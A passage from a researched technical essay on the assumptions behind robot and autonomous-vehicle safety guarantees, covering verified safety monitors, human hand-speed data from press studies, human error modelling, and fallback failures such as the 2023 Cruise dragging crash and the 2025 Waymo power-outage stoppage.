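| Without feedback from the formal checks | 72% |
| Without plain-English descriptions | 56% |

The full system repaired 35 of 36 runs, covering 12 different violations. A mistake by the language model slows the repair but can't produce a false guarantee, since the formal tool checks every proposal. Meng and colleagues used OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024. Current models would probably succeed more often and in fewer attempts.

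Repairs still took about 92 seconds in the small factory. The robot needs something safe to do in the meantime, which is easier to find for an arm on a bench than for a car on a motorway.

Even an instant repair would come too late for some violations. Meng and Kress-Gazit acknowledge that if the obstacle enters Aisle when the robot is already there, the robot has broken its safety requirement and no new skill can undo that. The same is true when a hand is in the path of a moving robot arm. If the worker's hand is 30 cm from the robot arm and moves toward it at 1.6 m/s while the arm approaches at 1 m/s, they meet after about 0.12 s. With the 0.1 s reaction time from the earlier example, the robot arm has barely begun to brake by then.

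### LeanSafeHRC

Designers can gain time by monitoring something that changes before harm occurs, such as the distance between the person and the robot. The response can then increase gradually as the distance shrinks. Rashid (2026), in *LeanSafeHRC*, wrote such a monitor in Lean 4, a language for writing programs and proving theorems about them. The proofs cover the code that runs, so nobody has to show separately that the program matches a verified model.

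The monitor receives the distance to the person, the robot's speed, the force between them, whether anyone is present, the robot's operating mode, and whether there is an emergency signal. It compares the first three with thresholds the designer set. It then assigns one of four risk levels and chooses one of four actions. Rashid orders the actions from least to most restrictive: continue, slow down, make a protective stop, and make an emergency stop.

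| Risk level | Typical cause | Permitted actions | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No threshold crossed | All four | Continue |
| Warning | Person inside the warning distance, or robot too fast | Slow down or either stop | Slow down |
| Danger | Person inside the stop distance, or too much force | Either stop | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Emergency signal | Emergency stop | Emergency stop |

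If several causes apply, the highest level counts. For example, excessive force leads to a protective stop even if the measured distance is safe.

Rashid proved that the monitor never chooses a forbidden action and lets the robot continue unhindered only when the risk level is "safe". He also proved minimal intervention, which means that no permitted action is less restrictive than the one the monitor chooses. The proof consists of checking the four rows of the table. At the warning level, for instance, the permitted actions have severities 1, 2 and 3, and the monitor chooses the one with severity 1. Minimal intervention matters because a monitor that always stopped the robot would satisfy the other two properties.

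Rashid also ran the monitor on seven invented situations that covered all four levels. It responded as intended each time, as the proofs had already guaranteed.

All three theorems hold for any choice of thresholds, even unsafe ones. In the earlier example, an arm moving at 1 m/s needed a protective distance of 1.3 m. If a designer set the stop distance to 5 cm and the warning distance to 10 cm, the monitor would let this arm continue at full speed 20 cm from a person's hand. Rashid leaves designers to justify the thresholds for each application. The intervention is also "minimal" only relative to his table of permitted actions.

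The proofs also take the sensor readings as given. If a camera reports a distance of 2 m when the person is 20 cm away, the monitor applies its rules correctly to the false reading and classifies the situation as safe. Rashid has not yet connected the monitor to a real robot or to live sensors. The monitor also evaluates each set of readings separately, so it treats a person running toward the arm the same as one walking away at the same distance. Rashid plans to add prediction and reasoning about time, which will need new proofs.

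### Monitors for learned controllers

Many newer robots use controllers that learned from examples, and nobody has written down what those controllers assume. Most monitors for them therefore look for signs that the robot is about to fail at its task. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes one monitor, Sentinel, which needs only recordings of successful runs and a description of the task. It checks whether the controller's planned actions stay consistent from one moment to the next, and uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about video, to judge whether the robot is making progress. Another monitor, SAFE, learns to recognise failures from the controller's internal representations, according to *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

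Both could still raise the alarm too late. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict a failure before the robot acts. Liu and colleagues first train a detector on recordings of successful and failed runs. A second program then predicts how the situation would look to that detector after the controller's proposed action, and uses the prediction to estimate the risk of failure. They report a good balance between accuracy and early warning, in simulation and on real robots. But a monitor trained on past failures may miss a new kind. It may also miss a worker's sudden reach, because the reach does not result from the robot's proposed action.

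Other researchers try to give learned controllers explicit conditions that software can check. Quartey developed skills that predict their effects as well as produce movements. A skill for moving a book might predict that the book will end up on the sofa. The robot can use these predictions to track its progress and make a new plan if something goes wrong.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) derives what a neural network must get right from the safety requirement and the rest of the system, so the designer doesn't have to guess it. The method first checks that the system would be safe if the network perceived everything perfectly. It then calculates the weakest assumption about the network's outputs that keeps the system safe, meaning the one that rules out as little as possible. A monitor checks the actual outputs against this assumption.

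### What the monitor assumes

Every monitor has assumptions of its own. Meng and Kress-Gazit's monitor uses the region each object is in, so it relies on accurate motion capture and a correct map of the regions. A designer could add a second monitor to check the first one's sensors, but that monitor would also rely on assumptions, as would any monitor added to check it.

This regress rules out a proof without assumptions, but earlier sections showed that no such proof exists for a physical system anyway. A monitor can still help if its assumptions are easier to test than the ones it checks. For example, an engineer can test a camera on a bench a million times before anyone works near the robot, but can't test a worker that way.

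A monitor also means two things have to go wrong before a violation passes unnoticed. Suppose the worker reaches in on one trip in a thousand, and the monitor misses one reach in a hundred. If the two failures are independent, an unnoticed reach happens once in 100,000 trips. But they may well not be independent. In poor light, for instance, the worker might lean further in to see the part, while the camera is less likely to detect her.

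The robot in Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023) tracks how well the assumptions behind its decision-making algorithms fit its surroundings and hardware, and uses the result to estimate whether it will succeed at a task. This method resembles the confidence tracking described earlier, but covers the whole robot instead of only its forecasts about people.

In practice, monitors can also check only the assumptions that somebody has stated. Monitors built from the written assumptions of Webster and colleagues' handover model, for example, would not have checked for objects slipping from the gripper. Dennis, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, treats monitoring as a way to validate the assumptions behind a proof. Designers therefore have a practical reason to follow Kress-Gazit and colleagues' advice to make assumptions explicit.

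### Relaxing too much

Each relaxation weakens the assumptions, which may then no longer be enough to ensure the guarantees. Some repair methods then weaken the guarantees too. Georgescu and colleagues note that a repair could always succeed by deleting every assumption and guarantee, leaving a specification that any controller satisfies.

Their data-bus example, described earlier, shows a milder form of this. The designer also required that the controller never grant access while the bus was inactive. When the bus became inactive, an earlier repair method deleted both this requirement and the assumption that the bus was always active, so the new controller could grant access while the bus was inactive.

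Georgescu and colleagues search for several repairs and rank them. If two repairs make the same assumptions, for instance, they prefer the one with the stronger guarantees. In all five of their case studies, they found repairs that kept every original guarantee.

Keeping every guarantee is also risky, because the software may choose an assumption because it is convenient, even if it is untrue. For example, one possible repair for the bus assumes that it will be active whenever the controller grants access. This makes the controller's task possible, but the bus has no obvious reason to behave that way. Georgescu and colleagues warn that designers may write assumptions to make synthesis succeed rather than to describe the real surroundings.

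For the robot cell, the equivalent would be to assume that the worker reaches in only when the arm is still. A monitor would eventually show that this is false, but only after she had reached in again while the arm was moving. If the designer instead accepts that she may reach in at any time, the guarantee has to change, for example to a limit on the force of any contact. Choosing that limit means deciding how much force a person should have to bear, which should not be left to repair software.

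## Do the assumptions match real people?

A designer who knew how people behave around a robot would have fewer assumptions to correct. One such assumption is a limit on how fast a hand can move, which researchers have measured for decades because power presses cut off fingers. Mistakes and habits are harder to measure and model.

### Five men in 1935

An operator at a power press is in a similar position to the worker in the robot cell. She starts the machine by pressing two buttons, one with each hand, and may then notice a crooked piece of metal and reach in to straighten it. Safety engineers call this an after-reach. The buttons must be far enough from the press that it closes before her hand reaches it, so engineers need a figure for how fast a hand can move.

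In *Evaluating the OSHA hand speed constant for stamping press applications*, Garnett, Davis and colleagues (2018) trace the usual hand speed figure of 1.6 m/s to 79 trials that Löbl ran with five men in 1935. Each man pushed a lever, let go of it and touched a plate in a mock press. The fastest reached 1.58 m/s, which Löbl took to be the limit of human hand speed. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) added the rounded figure to its press rules in 1974. According to Garnett's *Revisiting the OSHA Hand Speed Constant* (2017), it was later adopted in American robot standards.

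### How fast people reach

In the 1980s, two US government researchers, Pizatella and Moll, built a mock press that could knock the workpiece out of place. Sixty machine operators each reached in to correct it eight times, four from buttons at waist height and four from buttons at shoulder height. Jensen (2018), in *Two-Hand Actuator Placement for Power Press Operation*, later analysed all 480 reaches. Garnett and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 60 students aged 19 to 30, who reached quickly for a target on a signal.

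| Who reached, and from where | Faster than 1.6 m/s | Faster than 2.0 m/s | 95% were slower than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators, waist height | 5–10% | 2–5% | 1.9 m/s |
| Operators, shoulder height | 10–25% | 5–10% | 2.1 m/s |
| Students, waist height | under 5% | none | 1.5 m/s |
| Students, shoulder height | over 90% | 60–70% | 2.8 m/s |

(The rows for operators count single reaches. The rows for students count people, using each person's average over three reaches.)

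The assumed physical limit depends partly on the height of the buttons. A hand on a low button has to move back and turn before it can go forward, while a hand on a high button can drop straight to the target. Mounting the buttons at waist height therefore makes the assumption more likely to hold.

A worker whose hands are free when the robot starts to move can be much faster. Garnett found that covering 95% of people aged 20 to 30 would then require a limit of 3.5 to 3.9 m/s, roughly twice what SARA shield has used. To meet that limit, Kim and colleagues' soldering robot, which is designed for a hand speed of 2 m/s and stops within 0.11 s, would need another 17 to 21 cm of clearance. The slower arm in the earlier example, with a total response time of 0.5 s, would need about another metre by the formula. But a hand moving at 3.5 m/s covers 70 cm in 0.2 s, and by then the worker's arm is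 fully stretched, so the real shortfall is probably smaller.

The students may have moved more boldly than a real operator would, because they were reaching toward a padded wooden frame that could not hurt them. But Garnett and colleagues also removed the fastest man from each set of results as a statistical outlier, although a speed limit is most likely to fail for fast people.

Both experiments also measured the average speed over the whole reach. A hand that starts and ends at rest, speeding up and slowing down evenly, has a top speed of twice its average. The difference doesn't matter for the distance between a button and a press, but it does for software like SARA shield, which keeps recalculating where the hand could go from its latest position. If the robot arm needs a tenth of a second to stop, the software has to allow for how far the hand can travel in its fastest tenth of a second.

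Pizatella and Moll concluded that protecting every operator would require raising the limit to 3.0 m/s, although Jensen's table includes reaches of 3.2 and 3.6 m/s. Jensen objects that this would put the buttons so far from the press that operators would have to lean forward on every cycle, and some people with shorter arms could not reach the press at all. He suggests that standards bodies consider covering a set percentage of reaches instead, much as rules on fall protection start at a certain height even though shorter falls sometimes kill.

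A limit that covers 95% of all reaches could still leave one quick young operator unprotected most of the time, because the same few people may make most of the fast reaches. NIOSH, the US institute where Pizatella and Moll worked, warned in 1987 that the existing rules did not adequately protect all press operators, especially young men. It suggested that employers consider testing individual operators and fitting barriers for those who exceed the limit. At the time, about 2,000 press operators a year suffered amputations, but NIOSH noted that poor training and other causes might also explain the injuries.

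### Walking and crossing the road

The limit of 1.6 m/s fits walking better than reaching. *Validity of Linear and Nonlinear Measures of Gait Variability* reports average preferred speeds of 1.43 m/s for younger participants and 1.27 m/s for older ones, and cites a worldwide reference value of 1.37 m/s for adults between 20 and 40. But these are averages at a comfortable pace, and the limit is only 12% above the younger group's average, so some people in a hurry will probably exceed it while still walking.

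On roads, the range is much wider. Pedestrians' top speeds ran from 1.8 to 12.4 m/s in the studies that IEEE's *Literature Review on Kinematic Properties of Road Users* (2022) surveyed. In the drone recordings from Aachen, Certad and colleagues found 1,464 cases of a pedestrian crossing in front of a car where there was no crosswalk, and the fastest of these pedestrians moved at 8.24 m/s.

At that speed, a pedestrian covers more than 16 m in two seconds. A car that allowed for this from everybody on the pavement could hardly move along a busy street. A maximum comes from one observation, which could be a sprinter or a tracking error. Designers would learn more from the share of pedestrians who exceed 2, 3 or 4 m/s, but Certad and colleagues give only maxima.

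Judging the assumption for a robot cell requires both the share of reaches that are fast and how often workers reach in. Jensen points out that the second figure, the number of after-reaches in, say, 100,000 machine cycles, is missing. Suppose the worker reaches in on one trip in a thousand, and a tenth of her reaches exceed 1.6 m/s. If the arm makes 1.2 million trips in ten years, there would be 120 violations. Most might do no harm, because she would also have to be close to the arm at the time. But an assumption that begins with "always" would almost certainly be false at some point in the arm's working life.

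### Mistakes in formal models

If a proof assumes that a person's hand stays away from the robot, even a slow hand is dangerous when it reaches in at the wrong moment. *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (Askarpour, 2020) surveys three ways to model what people do, including their mistakes.

Cognitive models imitate thinking. ACT-R represents memory and learning, and can help explain why people trust a machine too much. SOAR allows only one operation at a time, so it can't represent someone who signals to a robot while walking toward it. Researchers must translate such models into a form that verification tools accept, then simplify them heavily to keep the number of states manageable.

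Task models divide a job into small steps and usually describe only how to do it correctly. Probabilistic models assign a probability to each action, which requires a lot of data. Askarpour notes that location data from phones can show a person crossing a room but not handing an object to a gripper.

Errors fit most naturally into task models, as departures from the correct sequence of steps. Askarpour's survey lists simple types such as omitting a step, repeating it, doing it too early or too late, and reversing the order. Suppose the worker's task has five steps: press the buttons, wait for the arm to return, take the part, fit it, and check it. If she makes exactly one error, by omitting a step, repeating a step, or swapping two neighbouring steps, there are 5 + 5 + 4 = 14 possible faulty sequences.

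Three of the fourteen errors put the worker's hand in the path of the moving arm. She may forget to wait, try to take the part before waiting, or wait first and then press the buttons and reach in immediately. A model of a perfect worker contains none of these errors, so a tool checking it would find no danger.

A model that let her do any of the five actions at each step would allow 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences, including all three. It would also include behaviour so perverse that no useful controller could cope with it. An error model is a compromise between these extremes, and it rests on its own assumption, here that she slips at most once per part.

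Some researchers try to remove errors through design. Curzon and Blandford proved that machines built to certain design rules prevent particular mistakes people tend to make. Askarpour objects that this approach leaves out situations in which somebody still makes a mistake. The two buttons in the robot cell illustrate both points. They ensure that neither hand is in the path when the arm starts, but they don't protect a hand that arrives a second later.

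Askarpour's group wrote simple error types in temporal logic and checked the combined model of person and robot against a requirement for physical safety. Of the 32 entries in her summary table, this is the only one she marks as fully formal, covering errors and suited to work with robots. She was judging her own work, and the survey is from 2020, but the table suggests that the combination was rare.

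A model can represent fatigue and boredom as probabilities. Webster and colleagues allowed for the person in their handover model to become tired, bored or distracted, but set the probability that she disengages from the task to zero. If 5% of people had disengaged, the success rate in the final version would have been about 84% instead of 88%.

Others estimate such effects with statistical model checking, which involves running a model many times with random choices and counting how often things go well. According to *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026), Lestingi and colleagues use it with models of service robots, the people around them and their decisions. The technique can handle more detailed models of people than exhaustive checking can, but it gives an estimate instead of a proof.

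### When the robot changes the person

A designer can account for differences between people by measuring more of them. If 1,000 workers all stay below some speed, the next one probably will too. But measuring more people before installation doesn't show how they will behave after a year with the robot.

In the earlier example of a monitored arm, the worker reached into its path on one trip in a thousand, and an unnoticed reach happened once in 100,000 trips. Suppose trials give these figures and a company approves the robot on that basis. The robot works well and never hurts anybody, so the workers learn that nothing bad happens when they reach in, and after a year they do it on one trip in fifty. The assumed rate of one in a thousand was correct at approval, but working with the robot has made it false. An unnoticed reach now happens once in 5,000 trips, twenty times as often, although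 neither the robot nor the monitor has changed.

A very safe robot may make this worse. If the arm stops smoothly every time a hand comes near, people get little warning that reaching in is a bad idea.

Webster and colleagues checked whether human-related failures became more or less common over each volunteer's ten handovers, and found no significant change. But ten handovers are far too few to show whether people grow careless, and the volunteers knew that researchers were watching.

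Some assumptions stay more accurate than others as a worker gets used to the robot arm. She will reach in more often, but probably not much faster, so an assumed limit on her reaching speed will hold for about the same share of reaches. If a tenth of reaches are too fast, twenty times as many reaches still mean twenty times as many violations. An assumption that she keeps her hands out of the arm's path becomes less accurate as she reaches in more often.

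The designer needs an assumption that stays true once people have adapted to the robot built on it. Binny and Dixit found one for simulated vehicles through the repeated recalibration described earlier, but with people each round could take months. A company could at least treat approval as temporary and measure again, after a month and after a year, how often workers reach in.

### One handover, three methods

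Webster and colleagues' handover study shows how a designer can look for wrong assumptions before installation. In their corroborative method, designers test the same requirements with model checking, simulation and physical trials, and investigate every disagreement between the results. This revealed that the gripper could slip, which the formal model had left out.

That omission changed whether the robot met the standard for factory use. Webster and colleagues had required 95% of handovers to succeed in a factory and 60% in a research laboratory. The robot met both standards in the first formal model, but failed the factory standard once all three methods converged on a success rate of about 88%.

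They tested the robot against other requirements too. The table shows the results of the final versions.

| Requirement | Model checking | Simulation | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the person is not ready, don't hand over the object. | 100% | 53 of 53 | never arose |
| If the person is ready, hand it over. | 88.0% | 446 of 446 | 88 of 98 |
| Always release the object, decide not to, or time out. | 99.8% | 499 of 500 | 93 of 93 |
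| Don't close the hand when the person is too close. | not in the model | 500 of 500 | 25 of 25 |
| Start at restricted speed. | not in the model | 437 of 500 | 78 of 98 |

The last row describes a real fault that the formal model could not have revealed, because it did not include speeds. The robot sometimes moved too fast when it reset itself, probably depending on its starting position. Webster and colleagues recommend adding a speed limit for resets. (One sentence in their paper gives 78 failures in the trials, but the table shows 78 passes and 20 failures.)

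In the second row, the simulation result differs from the other two because the simulation used a different definition of "ready". In the trials, people were ready if an observer could see that they were, while in the simulation they were ready if the robot's sensors reported it. A robot that ignored a ready person because of a faulty sensor therefore failed in the trials but not in the simulation.

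The same definition undermines the first row. The simulation counted the person as "not ready" in 53 cases, which matches the number of sensor failures in those runs (32 in the pressure sensor and 21 in the location sensor). The simulated person did everything correctly in all 500 runs. So the simulation, like the model checking and the trials described earlier, seems not to have tested what the robot does when the person really isn't ready. Comparing methods can only expose assumptions that they don't all share.

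The close agreement on 88% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Webster and colleagues adjusted the simulated person's pulling force by trial and error until the failure rate roughly matched the trials. With 100 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 93%, so agreement to within 0.2 percentage points is partly luck.

Results also varied between people, which the average doesn't show. Four volunteers succeeded in all ten attempts, and one succeeded in only six. Webster and colleagues attribute every failure of the pressure sensor to people who pulled more gently than usual. The robot in effect relied on an assumption that people would pull with a minimum strength, which might exclude many of the frail patients such robots could one day serve.

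### Finding assumptions through hazards

Trials can expose a hidden assumption only if somebody happens to violate it. In a hazard analysis, analysts look for assumptions by systematically considering what could go wrong. Chakraborty and colleagues worked from an earlier analysis of a robot that helps people get dressed. That analysis covered the mistakes a user might make at each stage, and applied five guide words to the robot's behaviour: omission, commission, early, late and value.

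The same guide words could have helped with the handover. Applying "early" to "the robot lets go of the object" raises the question of what happens if the object falls before the person has it.

The dressing analysis had led to 146 requirements in ordinary English, and many of them point to something a designer might otherwise have taken for granted:

- The robot must respond when the user gets in its way, so a designer can't assume that users keep still.
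- It must tell a user who asks for a garment they are already wearing, so a designer can't assume that requests make sense.
- It must use other forms of communication when background noise is too loud, so a designer can't assume a quiet room.

Chakraborty and colleagues rewrote the requirements in the structured language of FRET, a NASA tool that translates restricted English into temporal logic. After splitting some requirements and merging duplicates, they had 117. The work took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the dressing robot.

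Much of that discussion concerned vague words. For one requirement, "timely" became "within 30 seconds". A "high level of accuracy" in detecting possible collisions became a probability of at least 0.9, a figure based on the expert's experience in the laboratory. This allows the robot to miss one possible collision in ten. It is useful to write down the number because many readers who would accept "high accuracy" would question a 10% miss rate.

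They then used FRET to check whether any robot could satisfy all the requirements in each category at once. Several groups of requirements failed at the first step, which Chakraborty and colleagues attribute to missing assumptions about the robot's starting state. FRET also found a contradiction. One rule required the robot to confirm an ambiguous or risky command immediately. Two others required that, if the spoken command was incomplete or the room was noisy, the robot use several forms of communication before confirming. Chakraborty and colleagues propose a new wording for the first rule but don't report whether it removed the conflict.

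The check ran out of time on some groups of requirements, and it ignores probabilities. More importantly, it can find a missing assumption only if its absence makes the requirements impossible to satisfy. If the analysts never think of a hazard, the remaining requirements may still be consistent, and the check would then miss the omission.

### Would testing alone be better?

A sceptic could conclude from the handover study that formal proof adds little, because the formal model gave the right success rate only after Webster and colleagues had corrected it with results from simulations and trials. On this view, a company with a limited budget should spend it on more trials with more varied people. Webster and colleagues suggest relying mainly on experiments and real-world use when an interaction is complex.

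However, trials often miss rare failures. The software crash in the handover study occurred once in 500 simulations. If it were equally common on the real robot, the chance of seeing it in 100 trials would be only 18%.

Injuries should be much rarer than crashes. As a rule of thumb, n hours of testing without a failure gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n per hour. The limit mentioned earlier for collaborative robots is fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show that a robot meets it, a company would need three million hours without a dangerous failure, or more than 340 years of continuous operation.

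Trials also have assumptions. The handover trials used ten people who had practised, most of them roboticists, and the press experiment used students and a machine that could not injure anyone. An engineer who applies the results elsewhere has to assume that other people will behave the same way, which is close to the exchangeability that conformal prediction requires.

Proof and testing are most useful together. A sample of 240 reaches is too small to show much about injury rates, but it is large enough to estimate that around one in twenty reaches is faster than 2 m/s. With a proof that the arm always stops in time for slower hands, a designer can use that estimate to learn about injuries. The sceptic is right that the serious mistakes in the handover study were in the assumptions, so a designer should test those before refining the proof. But the designer needs the proof to know which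 measurements matter.

### What to measure

To choose among limits of 1.6, 2.0 and 3.5 m/s, engineers need data from ordinary workplaces on how often people reach toward a moving robot and how far the hand travels while the robot is stopping. They also need to know how both figures vary with age, fatigue, time pressure and bench layout. For roads, the equivalent would be the share of pedestrians who exceed each speed at each kind of location.

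Wearable motion sensors could collect much of this data. Garnett compared them with a laboratory camera system and found an average difference of 0.19 m/s, which he considered good enough to make them viable on a factory floor. That is still a large error near the limit, since a hand measured at 1.5 m/s might be moving at 1.7 m/s.

If fast reaches are rare and short, a limit of 2.0 m/s with a modest margin may be enough. If they are common, the designer has to leave more space, accept more stops, or limit the energy of the robot's arm so that contact does no harm. The data can't determine how many violations of the limit are acceptable.

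The amount of data needed is manageable. By the same rule of thumb, showing that violations occur in fewer than one in 100,000 trips takes 300,000 trips without a violation. An arm that makes 1.2 million trips in ten years makes 10,000 a month, so thirty robot cells could supply the data in one month, and one cell could supply it in two and a half years. Using thirty cells would also cover more people, but only a study that follows the same workers for a year or more could show whether they grow careless.

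## Is there a safe state to fall back to?

Somebody will eventually exceed whatever limits the data support, and the robot then needs a fallback. Most of the designs described so far slow the robot down or stop it. Kress-Gazit and colleagues likewise suggest that a monitor could respond to a deviation by shutting the robot down or switching it to a safe mode. These fallbacks, like SARA shield's safety proof, all rest on the assumption that a stopped robot harms nobody.

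An arm bolted to a bench can usually fall back to standing still. If its brakes hold without power, it can stay still for a week, and a worker who bumps into it will probably get a bruise at worst.

It is false if the arm has pressed her hand against the bench. Stopping ends the movement but not the pressure, and locked brakes may keep her from pulling free. The proof for the cell therefore needs one more assumption, where *halted* means that the arm has stopped partway and *trapped* means that it is pinning part of her body:

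G (*halted* → ¬*trapped*)

This is easy to overlook. None of the four actions available to Rashid's verified monitor moves the robot away from the person. If the robot trapped someone's hand, the monitor would select a protective stop, as its proofs require, and leave the hand trapped. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey from Xspark AI and several universities, recommends a fast local reaction to dangerous contact, which may be to stop, limit the force or withdraw.

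### Robots that cannot simply stop

The survey concludes that no single response is safe for every robot. The table applies some of its suggestions to four cases.

| Robot | If it just stops | Possible fallback | What the fallback assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm pressing on a hand | The pressure continues. | Back away slowly. | The hand is not caught in the gripper. |
| Standing humanoid without power | It topples. | Kneel before the power runs out. | The balance control works and the floor is clear. |
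| Robot holding up a patient | She may fall, or hang in mid-step. | Lower her into a chair. | A chair is there and the motors still work. |
| Car in traffic | Others may hit it or get stuck behind it. | Pull over. | There is room, and nobody is under the car. |

Suppose the humanoid weighs 60 kg, is 1.7 m tall, and loses power while leaning two degrees. If it topples like a rigid pole, it hits the floor after about 1.5 seconds. Its centre of mass drops about 0.8 m, which releases about 470 J. Even 1% of that would exceed the 0.49 J limit for a blunt impact on a hand. The robot can land on anyone within 1.7 m, and a person walking toward it covers another 2.4 m during the fall, so people would have to stay about 4 m away, compared with 1.3 m for the arm in the earlier example.

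Kneeling avoids the fall but needs power and working motors, which the robot may be losing. The survey therefore advises that a robot accept a task only if it would have enough energy left to end the task safely, and that balance and braking keep working when the network fails.

A robot that supports a patient could let her take her own weight again, but then it relies on her ability to stand. Kress-Gazit and colleagues ask how far a robot can trust a person in such situations. They want designers to measure both whether she can do the task at all and her current state, such as how tired she is. A patient who stood unaided at the start of a therapy session may not be able to at the end.

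Designers can sometimes build a safe state into the hardware. A harness on a ceiling rail would hold the patient even if the robot lost power, but the patient could walk only under the rail. A humanoid upper body on a wide wheeled base doesn't need to balance, though it can't climb stairs.

BSI, the British standards body, says the existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks don't cover the hazards of industrial robots that balance actively, although companies already use such machines. Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, ranks stability first among safety concerns about humanoids.

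ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power". In June 2026 it was still a committee draft. It will apply only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out rehabilitation robots and anything people wear or ride, so it won't cover the patient-supporting robot.

China's industry ministry is also consulting on plans for nine mandatory standards for humanoids, including one on mechanical safety, according to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a report by Zhou and Zhang (2026) for the news agency Xinhua. These are plans to write standards, so they don't yet settle what a humanoid should do when it loses its balance.

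### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of an empty driverless taxi owned by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her at 18.6 mph (8.3 m/s), ran over her with one wheel and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph.

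Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to find the technical cause, traced the second movement to the software's misclassification of the collision, according to the report Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. The software's response to a collision depended partly on what the car had hit and where. Just before the impact, the laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and recorded a side impact. Recording a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but for a side impact the software directed the car to pull over to the outermost lane.

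The car was already in the outermost lane. But somebody had mislabelled the edge of that lane on its map, so the software didn't accept the spot as a place to stop.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, but a fault detector ended the dragging. The woman's body held back the car's movement, so the wheels turned by different amounts, and the mismatch triggered a degraded mode in which the car stopped. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

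(Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the published version has many redactions. Koopman advises readers to assume that the report shows Cruise in the best possible light. That matters less for the findings above, since they count against the company.)

Pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car. The software in effect checked this with the same tracking system that had just lost track of the woman. A fallback should not depend on information the emergency may have destroyed, and a collision is likely to destroy information about whatever is closest to the car. Koopman recommends that a car stay still after a collision until the position of everyone nearby is clear, and wait briefly for remote staff to look.

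Designers of automated cars call the stopped state at the end of a fallback a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. He also suggests that Cruise's car moved so soon because the company had been heavily criticized when its earlier cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 vehicles. Cruise changed the software so that a car in the same situation would stay where it was. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles when the crash happened. The chance of at least one such collision by then would be about 39% at a rate of one per 10 million miles, and 5% at one per 100 million. One crash is little evidence,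 but it fits the higher rate better.

### When a whole fleet stops

The opposite fallback, staying put and asking for help, caused trouble in the same city two years later. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights at major junctions. Waymo had about 1,000 driverless taxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many stopped. AP's *Waymos Caused Chaos During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars standing in the middle of junctions while other drivers swerved.

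Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends remote staff a request to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Waymo suspended the service, instructed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

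This is the company's own account, and it doesn't include how many cars got stuck or for how long. Axios reported that mobile networks also failed that day, which could have delayed the answers too.

Such a system can fail suddenly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 20 people each answer one request a minute, or 1,200 an hour in total. On a normal day, 1,000 cars send 200 requests an hour, and staff answer nearly all of them at once. In a power cut, each moving car sends 1.5 requests an hour, so the total rises to 1,500, more than the staff can handle. The queue grows until about 200 cars are waiting, because the 800 still moving then send 1,200 requests an hour, as many as the staff can answer. Each car then blocks the road for about ten minutes per request.

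A single car that waits at a junction for a few seconds is a minor nuisance, and its request for help makes its next move safer. The design therefore looks sound when cars are considered one at a time, but it assumed that they would seldom need help at the same moment. A power cut breaks that assumption for every car in the area. Axios warns that after an earthquake or a fire, hundreds of stopped cars could block emergency vehicles. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some of the taxis were blocking one another, so staff may have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the software treats each car as independent.

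A formal specification could easily have allowed the problem too, because a ten-minute wait satisfies G (*ask* → F *answer*). The designer needs a deadline, an assumption about how many cars ask at once, and another fallback for a car that gets no answer in time.

Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, but it also means relying more on the cars' decisions, which the company had been checking as a precaution.

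### Handing control to a person

The remote staff in San Francisco only confirmed decisions. In other designs, a person takes over completely. Li, Sadigh and colleagues (2014), in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, worked out how to build a controller that drives by itself and calls on the driver only when necessary. They set four criteria:

- The controller decides whether to call her from what has happened so far, without relying on predictions.
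- It calls her as little as possible, weighing the chance that it will otherwise fail against the cost of making her take over.
- It warns her at least T time steps before any unsafe state it could reach.
- It drives correctly until the warning and for the next T − 1 steps.

Li and colleagues' method is useful when no controller can meet the specification alone. In that case, the synthesis software can calculate a counterstrategy, a plan for how the surroundings could behave that would make any controller fail. Li and colleagues represent it as a graph of the situations that could arise, and use it to look for the conditions that the car should monitor.

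In one example, car A has to follow car B and can see two squares ahead. A third car, C, may cut in and block both A's view and its path after two steps. If A's driver needs one step to respond, A can wait for C's first move before warning her. If she needs two, A has to warn her before C has moved, when C might still go somewhere else. A slower driver therefore gets more false alarms, and people who get many false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously.

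Li and colleagues take T as given and assume that the driver takes control within T steps of a warning. They leave more complex models of drivers to future work. The fallback thus also assumes that the driver is paying attention whenever the car warns her. The proof doesn't cover how well she drives afterwards.

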